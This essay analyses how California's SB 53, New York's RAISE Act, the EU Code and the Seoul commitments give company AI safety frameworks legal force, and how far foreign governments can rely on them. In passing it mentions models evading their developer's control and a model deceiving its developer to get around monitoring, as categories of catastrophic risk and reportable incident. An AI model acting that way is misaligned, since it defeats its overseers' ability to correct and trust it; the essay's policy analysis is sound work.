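# Turning voluntary AI safety frameworks into law, and whether foreign states can rely on the result

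## Company safety frameworks and the move to give them legal force

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company describes how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what it will do when a model reaches a set danger level. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and other large developers followed. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily, but since 2025 California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China have codified some of the promises, meaning that they have given them legal force by statute, regulation, approved code or technical standard.

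Governments elsewhere have a stake in the result, because people almost anywhere can use or misuse a model released in California or Beijing. On 1 September 2026, officials in a country with no leading AI company of its own could read in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) that a forthcoming model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote that such a model needs stronger safeguards before release. It released the model two days later and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened the protections.

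If the ministry believes the safeguards hold, it can leave its plans for hospitals and power grids unchanged. If it doubts them, it has to pay for faster software repairs, block the model, or take the matter up with Washington. A government relies on a foreign company when it changes its own policy because it expects the company to keep to its restraint. Does the ministry have better grounds for reliance if a law backs the company's document?

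### What a framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept of such frameworks in 2023. A typical framework starts with risk categories, the kinds of catastrophe the company looks for. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which models do the work of building more powerful models. For each category, the company describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its existing precautions would no longer be enough. Evaluations test how close a model is to that threshold. Safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or limits on who gets access, apply once a model reaches it. Security measures protect the model's weights,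 the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the safeguards.

Not every company's framework has every part. METR found that all twelve frameworks included safeguards for release and provided for their own revision, while eleven covered security for model weights and nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, so the pledges that interest a foreign ministry most were less common than the clauses that let a company change its framework.

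OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI grades most of these in three tiers. On the weapons scale, a Tier 1 model gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts. A Tier 2 model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

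Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests that measure its capabilities indirectly. Some of these tests can rule out that a model has reached a new capability tier but cannot establish that it has, so the company also uses outside evaluators and specialists who try to misuse the model. It treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better tools may draw more out of the same model later. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, "the model is not deployed" until further measures reduce it.

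That rule depends on what counts as "acceptable", which OpenAI decides, with recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group and, where it thinks fit, from outside experts. The scales are also uneven, since OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

OpenAI made the Astra designation under its Preparedness Framework, an older voluntary document, rather than the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presents as the document that California's law requires. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) explained that it keeps the older one for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* describes nearly the same capability, so the difference may not matter much in this case. Still, a foreign official who wants to know what the law covers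 first has to work out which of the two overlapping documents OpenAI has offered to the regulator.

### From Seoul to statute

Governments first tried a joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024 at an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to it, and Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among them. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and would "not develop or deploy" a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them.

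The companies set the thresholds themselves and kept the freedom to change their approach as long as they gave public reasons. This limits how far a government can rely on that sentence, though its strong wording makes planning around it understandable. The commitments also treat governments unequally. Companies should share sensitive details with "trusted actors", and the only governments the text names in that role are the companies' "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. Other governments can count only on the public version.

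METR's December 2025 list of companies with published frameworks, compiled ten months after the deadline, lacks six of the original sixteen signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. By that count, Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, had published no framework for a foreign government to read. Companies that did publish frameworks could rewrite them, which is a large part of why people wanted legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts how, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development.

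In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill much tougher than a pledge. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have faced new liability if a model caused or materially enabled "critical harms", and would have had to build in a way to shut a model down completely. Cloud computing providers would have had to monitor customers who were developing AI.

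Each of these provisions drew opposition. People who release open models worried about the shutdown rule because they cannot shut down copies running on other people's machines. Monitoring by cloud providers raised fears of surveillance and of competitors having to share business information. Critics also objected that the fixed computing threshold might in time cover routine models and miss small, efficient ones that are dangerous.

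Governor Gavin Newsom cited that last objection when he vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models. The American laws that later passed did little to meet this objection. Their main duties apply to companies that train models above the same computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. The drafters of California's next bill considered letting the state's attorney general propose bringing in smaller developers, but abandoned the idea.

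Newsom also asked three scholars to lead a study of what California should do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It argued partly from history, noting that tobacco and oil companies had known more about the harm their products did than they told the public, and that independent checks might have revealed it sooner. The report did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but it pointed out that outsiders could see little, citing a 2024 transparency index that gave major developers an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them.

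The group recommended public disclosure, independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Bommasani and colleagues noted that competition might discourage companies from adopting frameworks, and called for policy incentives so that developers "create and follow through on stated safety practices". This shifted the aim towards compliance, since companies at Seoul had been asked to write a framework but nobody outside the company had been given the power to enforce it.

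The EU published its Code of Practice for makers of general-purpose models in July 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's much lighter successor to SB 1047, in September, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December. Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026. China has used national standards, some binding and some voluntary.

### What passed and what failed

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine of these texts to see how much they share. Its analysis runs to June 2026. Six of the texts are American state laws or bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois S.B. 315 and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a model law that Anthropic proposed. The comparison does not include Chinese standards.

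All nine texts require developers to have a safety framework, publish it (with sensitive parts removed if necessary), assess the risks of their models and take measures to reduce those risks. The texts differ most in scope. The state laws concentrate on harms involving more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also includes harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

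CSIS's other main finding is that bills close to what companies already did became law and stricter ones failed. The evidence for this is suggestive but limited, because only one of the nine bills, SB 1047, failed outright. The rest of the pattern comes from clauses that legislators deleted from drafts. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred a company from releasing a model in New York if doing so created an "unreasonable" risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the final text omits that ban. New York and California also both dropped a draft requirement for outside evaluation of models. Illinois kept such a requirement, which is the clearest exception to the pattern and a sign that stricter rules can become law.

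The agreement among jurisdictions is also weaker evidence for their approach than it looks, because five legislatures that consult the same people will tend to reach the same answer whether or not it is a good one. CSIS attributes the agreement to "coevolution", meaning that the same few companies and many of the same experts took part in each process. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a lead writer of the California report and a vice-chair of an EU working group on the Code.

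For the foreign ministry, a law that matches existing practice has an advantage and a drawback. Companies can readily obey it and have less reason to fight it, but it also has the weaknesses of that practice. CSIS cites ratings by the group SaferAI of companies with published frameworks, in which the highest score for the maturity of risk management was 34%.

### Three things codification can do

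Giving a framework "legal force" can mean three separate things. A law can require a company to publish a framework, require it to follow the framework it has published, or set what the framework must say.

Suppose a company's safety framework says it will not release a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place, and the company then wants to release one without them. If the law requires only that a framework exist, the release does not violate that requirement, though it may damage the company's reputation. If the law requires the company to follow its framework, the release is a violation unless the company rewrites the passage first. A law that sets minimum content for frameworks can also prevent that rewrite, because the new version must still meet the minimum.

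The instruments differ on all three. The Seoul commitments called for companies to have a framework but had no legal force. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. It also lists subjects that the framework must address, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the company chooses where the thresholds lie. The EU Code specifies more of the content. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, but the company still decides where the tiers lie. In China the state writes the requirements itself, and only some of its standards are binding.

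Unlike the duties that survived in the state laws, the deleted New York ban would have applied whatever a company's own framework contained. Without it, the decision whether to release a model can be left to the company. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's skill at finding security flaws, and gave access only to a limited set of vetted organisations. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have decided otherwise.

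The table below lists the main instruments with their dates and supervisors. It omits the Illinois law, which the state had only just approved when CSIS finished its comparison. The California bodies come from TensorFeed's summary of SB 53.

| Instrument | In force | Supervising body |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
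| EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 (enforcement powers from 2 August 2026) | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Chinese national AI standards | Varies by standard | Cyberspace Administration of China |

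## How a legal duty can make a promise believable to another state

A foreign ministry can read an AI company's safety framework to learn what the company intends to do. To rely on the framework, the ministry also needs a reason to think the company will follow it when a rival is ahead and the safeguards are delaying a launch. Economists and political scientists call a promise a credible commitment if others can expect it to be kept because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Their examples are mostly house sales, royal debts and threats of war. The reasoning applies quite well to a company's promises to its regulator, but less well to its promises to a foreign government.

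### Tying one's own hands

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. Saying so achieves little, because any buyer would say it. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than the house is worth, and the seller can see that.

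Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Schelling explains that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", since few people would lend to a company that no court could hold to the loan's terms. A safety law could make an AI company's safety promises believable in the same way.

Such arrangements can also fail, because the seller might find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. A safety law has the same weakness for a foreign state, because the company owes its duty to California or the European Union, which can waive it without asking the ministry. Vague terms are another problem, because if applying a penalty takes judgement and would hurt both sides, both will look for reasons not to apply it.

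When a promise concerns something outsiders cannot observe, Schelling proposed tying the bargain to something they can. For example, an employer pays a salesman by commission because effort is hard to measure. This may be part of why safety laws focus on published documents and reporting deadlines. A regulator can easily tell whether a report arrived on time, but not how hard the company looked for a dangerous capability.

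Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can show they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, so that they suffer a penalty only if they go back on their word, or they can sink costs, as when they pay to mobilise troops whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon left open why real leaders do not always follow the logic that rules out bluffing in the model.

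A fine for breaking a framework ties a company's hands by making a later breach more expensive. Money already spent on a testing laboratory does not, because the company has lost it whether or not it skips the tests next year. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos was a costly signal of the same kind as the laboratory spending. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, reports that the company still published a 244-page account of the model. The sales Anthropic gave up are evidence of its priorities at the time, but they do not make it more expensive for the company to decide differently about the next model.

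*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more types, based on when the signaller incurs the cost and whether it depends on later conduct. Installment costs arise in the future whatever the signaller does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. The signaller incurs reducible costs at once but can recover some of them by keeping the promise.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They suggest that public commitments to test models tie hands, while investment in testing facilities sinks costs. Continuing verification of AI systems imposes installment costs, and work on models whose reasoning people can interpret has costs that a developer may later offset. In a case study of companies that release language models, they judged that Anthropic had sent a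 costly signal by holding back its Claude model until another company released a similarly capable one. They also warned that companies may weigh such costs differently from governments, so a ministry could misread a commercial decision as a promise.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, disputes how often states tie their hands. Looking mainly at Cold War crises, Reiter argues that they avoid doing so because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and make flexible commitments instead. An AI company that fears losing a race has a similar motive to keep its commitments flexible, though the stakes are much lower than in nuclear war. METR's finding that all twelve published frameworks provided for their own revision fits Reiter's account better than Schelling's.

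### What makes a duty legal

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes legal commitments by three properties that can vary separately. Obligation means a rule legally binds those it covers. Precision means the rule clearly defines what they must do. Delegation means a third party has authority to interpret and apply it. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere was binding and quite precise but delegated almost nothing. America's main antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, is imprecise, but courts have strong powers to apply it. The paper counts both as fairly hard law.

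By this measure, the Seoul commitments scored low on obligation and delegation, however firm their wording. California's SB 53 scores higher on both because it is binding and the attorney general can sue companies. Its precision depends largely on the companies, which have a reason to word their thresholds more loosely once their safety frameworks bind them. Codification could therefore make a promise more enforceable but less precise.

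Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could study whether harder law increases it. The ministry also has to separate how hard a law is from whether companies comply with it, because a company may find it cheaper to break a binding, precise and enforceable duty than to follow it.

### The company's choice

Let G be what a company gains by breaking its framework, for instance by releasing a model before the promised safeguards are ready. Let q be the chance that the authorities catch and penalise it, and F the fine. L stands for the other losses it can expect, such as a court injunction that halts sales, cancelled contracts and damage to its reputation. A company that cares only about money will break the framework if

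G > qF + L.

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a fine of $1 million, the most that California can impose for one violation, equals under eleven minutes' revenue. A fine of 3% of annual revenue, roughly the EU's ceiling for makers of general-purpose models, would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

Suppose, for illustration, that skipping a safeguard brings a launch forward by four weeks and that the new model earns $100 million a week. G is then $400 million. The $1 million fine could not deter the company even if punishment were certain, so L would have to provide nearly all the deterrence. The $1.5 billion fine alone would be enough if the company put the chance of a penalty above about 27%. Below that, L would have to provide the rest.

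L could easily be the larger term. An injunction that stopped a tenth of this company's sales for 30 days would cost it about $410 million in revenue and would be harder to budget for than a capped fine. Hospitals and banks that would have ignored a dispute over the wording of a voluntary pledge might cancel contracts after an official finding that their supplier had broken safety law. Evidence disclosed in an enforcement case may also help people who sue for damages.

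Some of L exists without any law, because a company that breaks a voluntary pledge can still lose customers and staff. The law's effect on the company's choice is therefore the expected fine, qF, plus any change the law makes to L. The law could in principle reduce L, if customers stopped holding a violation against a company once it had paid the fine.

Small penalties may reassure foreign observers even less than the arithmetic implies. In Quek's experiments, low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones for three of the four types, including tied hands, while high costs made a clear difference. Only reducible costs helped even when small. The experiments did not test regulatory fines, so they are at most a hint about how a ministry would read a statute. Still, their results agree with the formula, and a $1 million fine by itself should probably not reassure a ministry much.

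### The home government as a second promiser

So far we have treated q as just a number, but it depends on whether someone decides to investigate and go to court. The company's promise to keep its framework therefore depends on a second promise, usually unspoken, that the home government will enforce the law and leave it in place.

England's kings had trouble making that sort of promise to their creditors. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal, and the lenders did not get it back until 1628. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges for unwelcome rulings. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that these limits solved the problem. Government debt rose from about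 £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which they take as a sign that lenders had come to believe the government.

Historians disagree about how much of this the revolution explains. Cox (2012) reports in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* that, according to critics, the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and interest rates on government debt did not fall sharply afterwards. Cox proposes that a different set of reforms mattered. The borrowing also paid for a war with France, so demand for money rose along with the supply.

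In North and Weingast's account, Parliament protected lenders because it represented people with wealth to lend, who could veto a default that would have hurt them. Foreign governments have no such representation in Sacramento or Washington. If legislators there keep a safety law in force, they will do so for their own constituents, and foreigners will benefit only where they share those constituents' interests.

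The home government's aims can also change quickly. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before release. Three days later, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The directive concerned the government's own use of AI rather than safeguards for the public, but it shows that a government can cancel contracts to punish companies for restraint as well as for breaking a commitment.

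Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the second promiser by asking how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify a "type shift" problem, in which a government's intentions may change with its personnel or power. They also identify a "power shift" problem, in which penalties that look large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The power shift problem applies to companies too. If a company expects a decisive lead from its next model, G may exceed any fine that legislators had in mind.

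They regard sunk costs as a poor signal here, because an aggressive state would gladly bear them to be left alone until it was strong enough to act. Reducible costs look better to them. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They concede that this lies far outside normal policy. None of the existing safety laws gives a foreign government this kind of leverage.

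### From a law to foreign confidence

A law can hold a company to its promise only if it stays in force and covers the danger that worries the ministry. The authorities also have to be able to detect a breach and willing to punish it, and the company has to comply because it expects to be punished if it doesn't. The chances in the table are invented, and each one assumes that the conditions above it hold.

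| Condition | Invented chance | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| The law is still in force when the model comes out | 90% | 90% |
| It covers the danger that the ministry fears | 80% | 72% |
| The authorities would detect a breach | 70% | 50% |
| They would punish it | 60% | 30% |
| The company, expecting this, complies | 90% | 27% |

None of the individual figures is especially low, yet the law holds the company to its promise in only about 27% of cases. In the other 73%, the company may still keep its word for its own reasons. If the ministry has 50% confidence in the pledge alone, and the same figure applies to the cases where the law fails, then its confidence with the law in place is 27% plus half of 73%, or about 64%.

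In this example, codification raises the ministry's confidence by about 14 percentage points over the pledge alone. This upgrade equals r × (1 − p), where r is the chance that the whole chain holds and p is confidence in the pledge alone. If the ministry had already been 90% confident in the pledge, the same law would have added less than 3 points.

The example is generous to the law because it assumes that the law is as likely to hold when the company is tempted to break its word as when it is not. The same pressure, such as a foreign rival pulling ahead, could tempt the company to break its word and the government to let it. Suppose the company would have kept its word anyway in 70% of the cases where the law holds. The upgrade then falls to about 8 points. The ministry should therefore give more weight to how the law would hold up under such pressure than to its record in quiet years.

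Whether 8 or 14 points matters depends on the decision. Patell and Guest observe that a rival need not be certain of American restraint, only confident enough not to attack. Similarly, if a ministry would drop its costly hospital defences at 60% confidence, a rise from 50% to 64% would change its policy. A ministry that needs 95% would keep its defences.

### Two objections

CSIS found that the laws that passed mostly stay close to existing practice. Such laws can still add something, but by definition the upgrade shrinks towards zero as confidence in the pledge approaches certainty.

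But existing practice can change. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Google had delayed publishing system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a "frontier" model. Anthropic's abandoned pause commitment is another example. A ministry that is 90% confident in a practice today might be only 40% confident two years later, and the law in the table would then be worth 16 points. North and Weingast make the general point that the same rule has different effects depending on whether the ruler can readily revise it.

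This reply applies only to what the law fixes. If a company may still rewrite its framework, the law has preserved the freedom the company had when the framework was voluntary.

The other objection is that a government trying to win a technological race will not punish its own leading companies. North and Weingast's historical work supports this objection. It describes rulers who normally valued their reputation with lenders but often defaulted when a war threatened their survival. The ministry also cannot count on voters to object. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly if the United States seemed to gain.

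A race does not always lead a government to favour speed, however. Chatham House notes that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, reportedly at the US government's request. Because that request was ad hoc and did not enforce a legal duty, it is better evidence of the government's desire for control than of the strength of any statute. A country with several leading companies can also penalise one without giving up the race. Enforcement may not rest with the national government alone, and a state attorney general, a court or a regulator in another market may have different priorities, much as Parliament and the judges differed from the Crown.

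The objection still largely holds where the harm would fall mainly abroad. Safeguards meant to keep an AI model from helping someone make a contagious pathogen protect Californians as much as anyone, so California officials have reason to enforce them. Those officials have much less reason to risk political support over a safeguard that mostly protects another country's power grid, so the ministry should lower its estimate of punishment for violating one.

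## California's SB 53: holding companies to the frameworks they publish

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first American law to give AI companies' safety frameworks legal force. Each large company still writes its own framework, but California's attorney general can now sue the company for breaking it. The benefit to a foreign ministry depends on the law's wording, especially a clause on how companies may change their frameworks.

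### Which companies and dangers the law covers

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), adds a chapter to the state's Business and Professions Code. Section 22757.11 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

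Only large developers have to write a framework. A start-up with billions from investors but no product to sell could train an equally powerful model without writing one. It would still have to publish a basic description of the model when releasing it and report serious incidents.

The computing threshold leaves gaps too. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had crossed it by October 2025, though other major companies would probably follow soon. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack, or to trick into ignoring their safeguards, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

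A framework under SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which also has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
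- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The wording on cyberattacks should worry a ministry planning for attacks on hospitals. If a criminal gang uses a model to break into hospital systems but chooses the targets and directs each stage itself, a human is overseeing the attack, so it may fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk however much damage it does. Company frameworks often cover hacking both with and without human oversight. The attorney general could argue that a company must comply with everything in the framework it publishes, but the company could reply that section 22757.11(g) defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks. The ministry would be unwise to count on the attorney general's broader reading.

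The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and under section 5(d) the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. SB 53 therefore offers almost nothing to a foreign government that mainly fears what the American military might do with a model. It is more useful to one that fears terrorists or runaway models, because the definition does not require the victims to be in California.

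### What companies have to write and report

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects. Several concern the decision to release a model: how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews those mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Others concern the company's operations, such as protecting unreleased model weights from theft, responding to incidents and managing the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The framework must also cover outside evaluators, national and international standards, internal governance and how the company updates the framework.

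The company has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, which is a weak requirement. A company could probably satisfy the item on outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them.

Section 22757.12(c) requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, describe how much outside evaluators were involved, and list other steps they took to fulfil their framework. A company that already publishes a system card can include all of this in it.

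Giving outsiders a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as releasing it, and neither does using it only inside the company. Internal use can still be dangerous, so section 22757.12(d) requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. They are exempt from the state's public records law.

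Section 22757.13 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe the bar for reporting as high, and the definition of a critical safety incident supports this. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the theft is reportable only once it has caused death or bodily injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. Loss of control of a model is reportable on similar terms. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

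From January 2027 the Office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. It may also designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter, and let developers follow that rule instead. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, calls this "cooperative AI federalism". The option applies only to incident reports, so a company would still have to follow its framework.

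Section 22757.12(e) bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincere belief would not excuse a company that had ignored obvious evidence against its claim.

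A company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or American national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. That text could be valuable evidence in a lawsuit, but the act gives no agency a right to ask for it routinely.

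### Employees who report dangers

The state would have to learn from employees much of what it cannot see for itself. SB 53 therefore adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which protect "covered employees" of frontier developers from retaliation. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

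In court, once an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who makes one. They must normally share the reports with officers and directors each quarter, but not share a report with anyone accused in it.

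San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that late amendments removed most of the value of the law's whistleblower protections. It objects that the definition of a covered employee excludes most people who work for AI companies. It reports that the law protects disclosures about only four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require that someone has already been hurt.

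The objection about which employees the law covers is sound, but the objection about which reports it protects goes too far. Section 1107.1 protects reports of any violation of the act, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, and reports of serious danger before anyone is hurt. The four incident types matter mainly because they determine which employees are covered.

SB 53 also preserves the rights of employees outside that group under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. An engineer on another team who learned that the company had skipped a test it promised in its framework could report that as a violation of law. If the framework had never promised the test, the engineer might have much weaker protection for reporting an equally serious danger.

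### Who can punish a violation

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but face no fine under this section.

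Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so customers, competitors, people harmed by a model and other governments cannot. The act does not define a single violation, so a court might treat a release without a promised safeguard as one breach or as many. The chapter on frameworks also does not give the attorney general power to stop a release, although section 5(c) preserves any remedies that other laws provide.

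The attorney general also needs staff to enforce the law. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants, and said it would need new money to do so. The department may need less than that, because it made the estimate when the bill still gave it the job of reviewing incident reports, but eight people is still a small staff for overseeing several of the world's richest companies.

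### One promise and three ways out of it

The legislature let companies decide what goes in their frameworks and reserved enforcement for the state. American regulators treat privacy policies in much the same way. A company largely decides what to promise about its customers' data, and regulators can act if it breaks those promises.

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the model's safety filter. The company now has such a model, but the filter is not ready and a rival is about to launch.

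If the company releases the model anyway, it breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the failure to follow the framework. The company must also publish a transparency report by the release, and if the report claims that the filter was working, that is a separate violation. An honest report would avoid this second violation, but the attorney general could use it as evidence of the first.

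The company can avoid the violation by rewriting its framework before the release. Section 22757.12(b)(2) lets it make a material change as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The company could write that a competitor was about to release a similar model, as long as that was true. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the revision clause would not have prevented that.

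The 30 days begin when the company makes the change, so it might adopt a weaker framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework almost a month later. It is unclear whether that would be lawful. The attorney general could argue that a company must follow the framework on its website, because the same sentence of the law requires it to publish the framework and to follow it. The company's best reply would be that a 30-day allowance makes little sense if changes take effect only on publication, which seems to fit the clause slightly better. However, the change would be harder to hide because the company's transparency report would have to summarise the steps it had taken to follow its framework.

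This timing is a serious problem for anyone relying on the promise. A health ministry may need many months to replace vulnerable hospital software or stockpile a vaccine, and SB 53 does not guarantee it even a day's warning that a company is withdrawing a safeguard. Requiring companies to publish any weakening of a framework 90 days before acting on it would still leave them free to weaken it, but would make their promises much more useful abroad.

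A company can also avoid a breach by drafting its framework loosely. If it had promised only "appropriate safeguards" for models above level X, it could release the model without the filter and stay within the law, as long as it followed any review process its framework describes and did not mislead the public about the result. OpenAI's rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk is similarly loose, and a court would have trouble finding a breach unless OpenAI had skipped its own review or lied about it.

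The law probably limits how vague a framework can be. It penalises a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", and the attorney general could argue that a framework with no recognisable thresholds does not comply. How much detail is enough remains unsettled. The act's framework chapter expressly authorises regulations only about federal incident-reporting rules, so the answer will have to come from lawsuits, informal guidance or another statute.

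A well-advised company should therefore seldom need to break its framework openly. SB 53 is more likely to catch companies that breach their frameworks through haste or poor coordination, or that try to do so in secret. It also requires a company that drops a promise to do so publicly and give a reason, so customers and foreign officials can respond. The ministry can put most weight on promises specific enough that a company could clearly break them, but it has to keep checking that the company hasn't removed them.

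### What legislators took out

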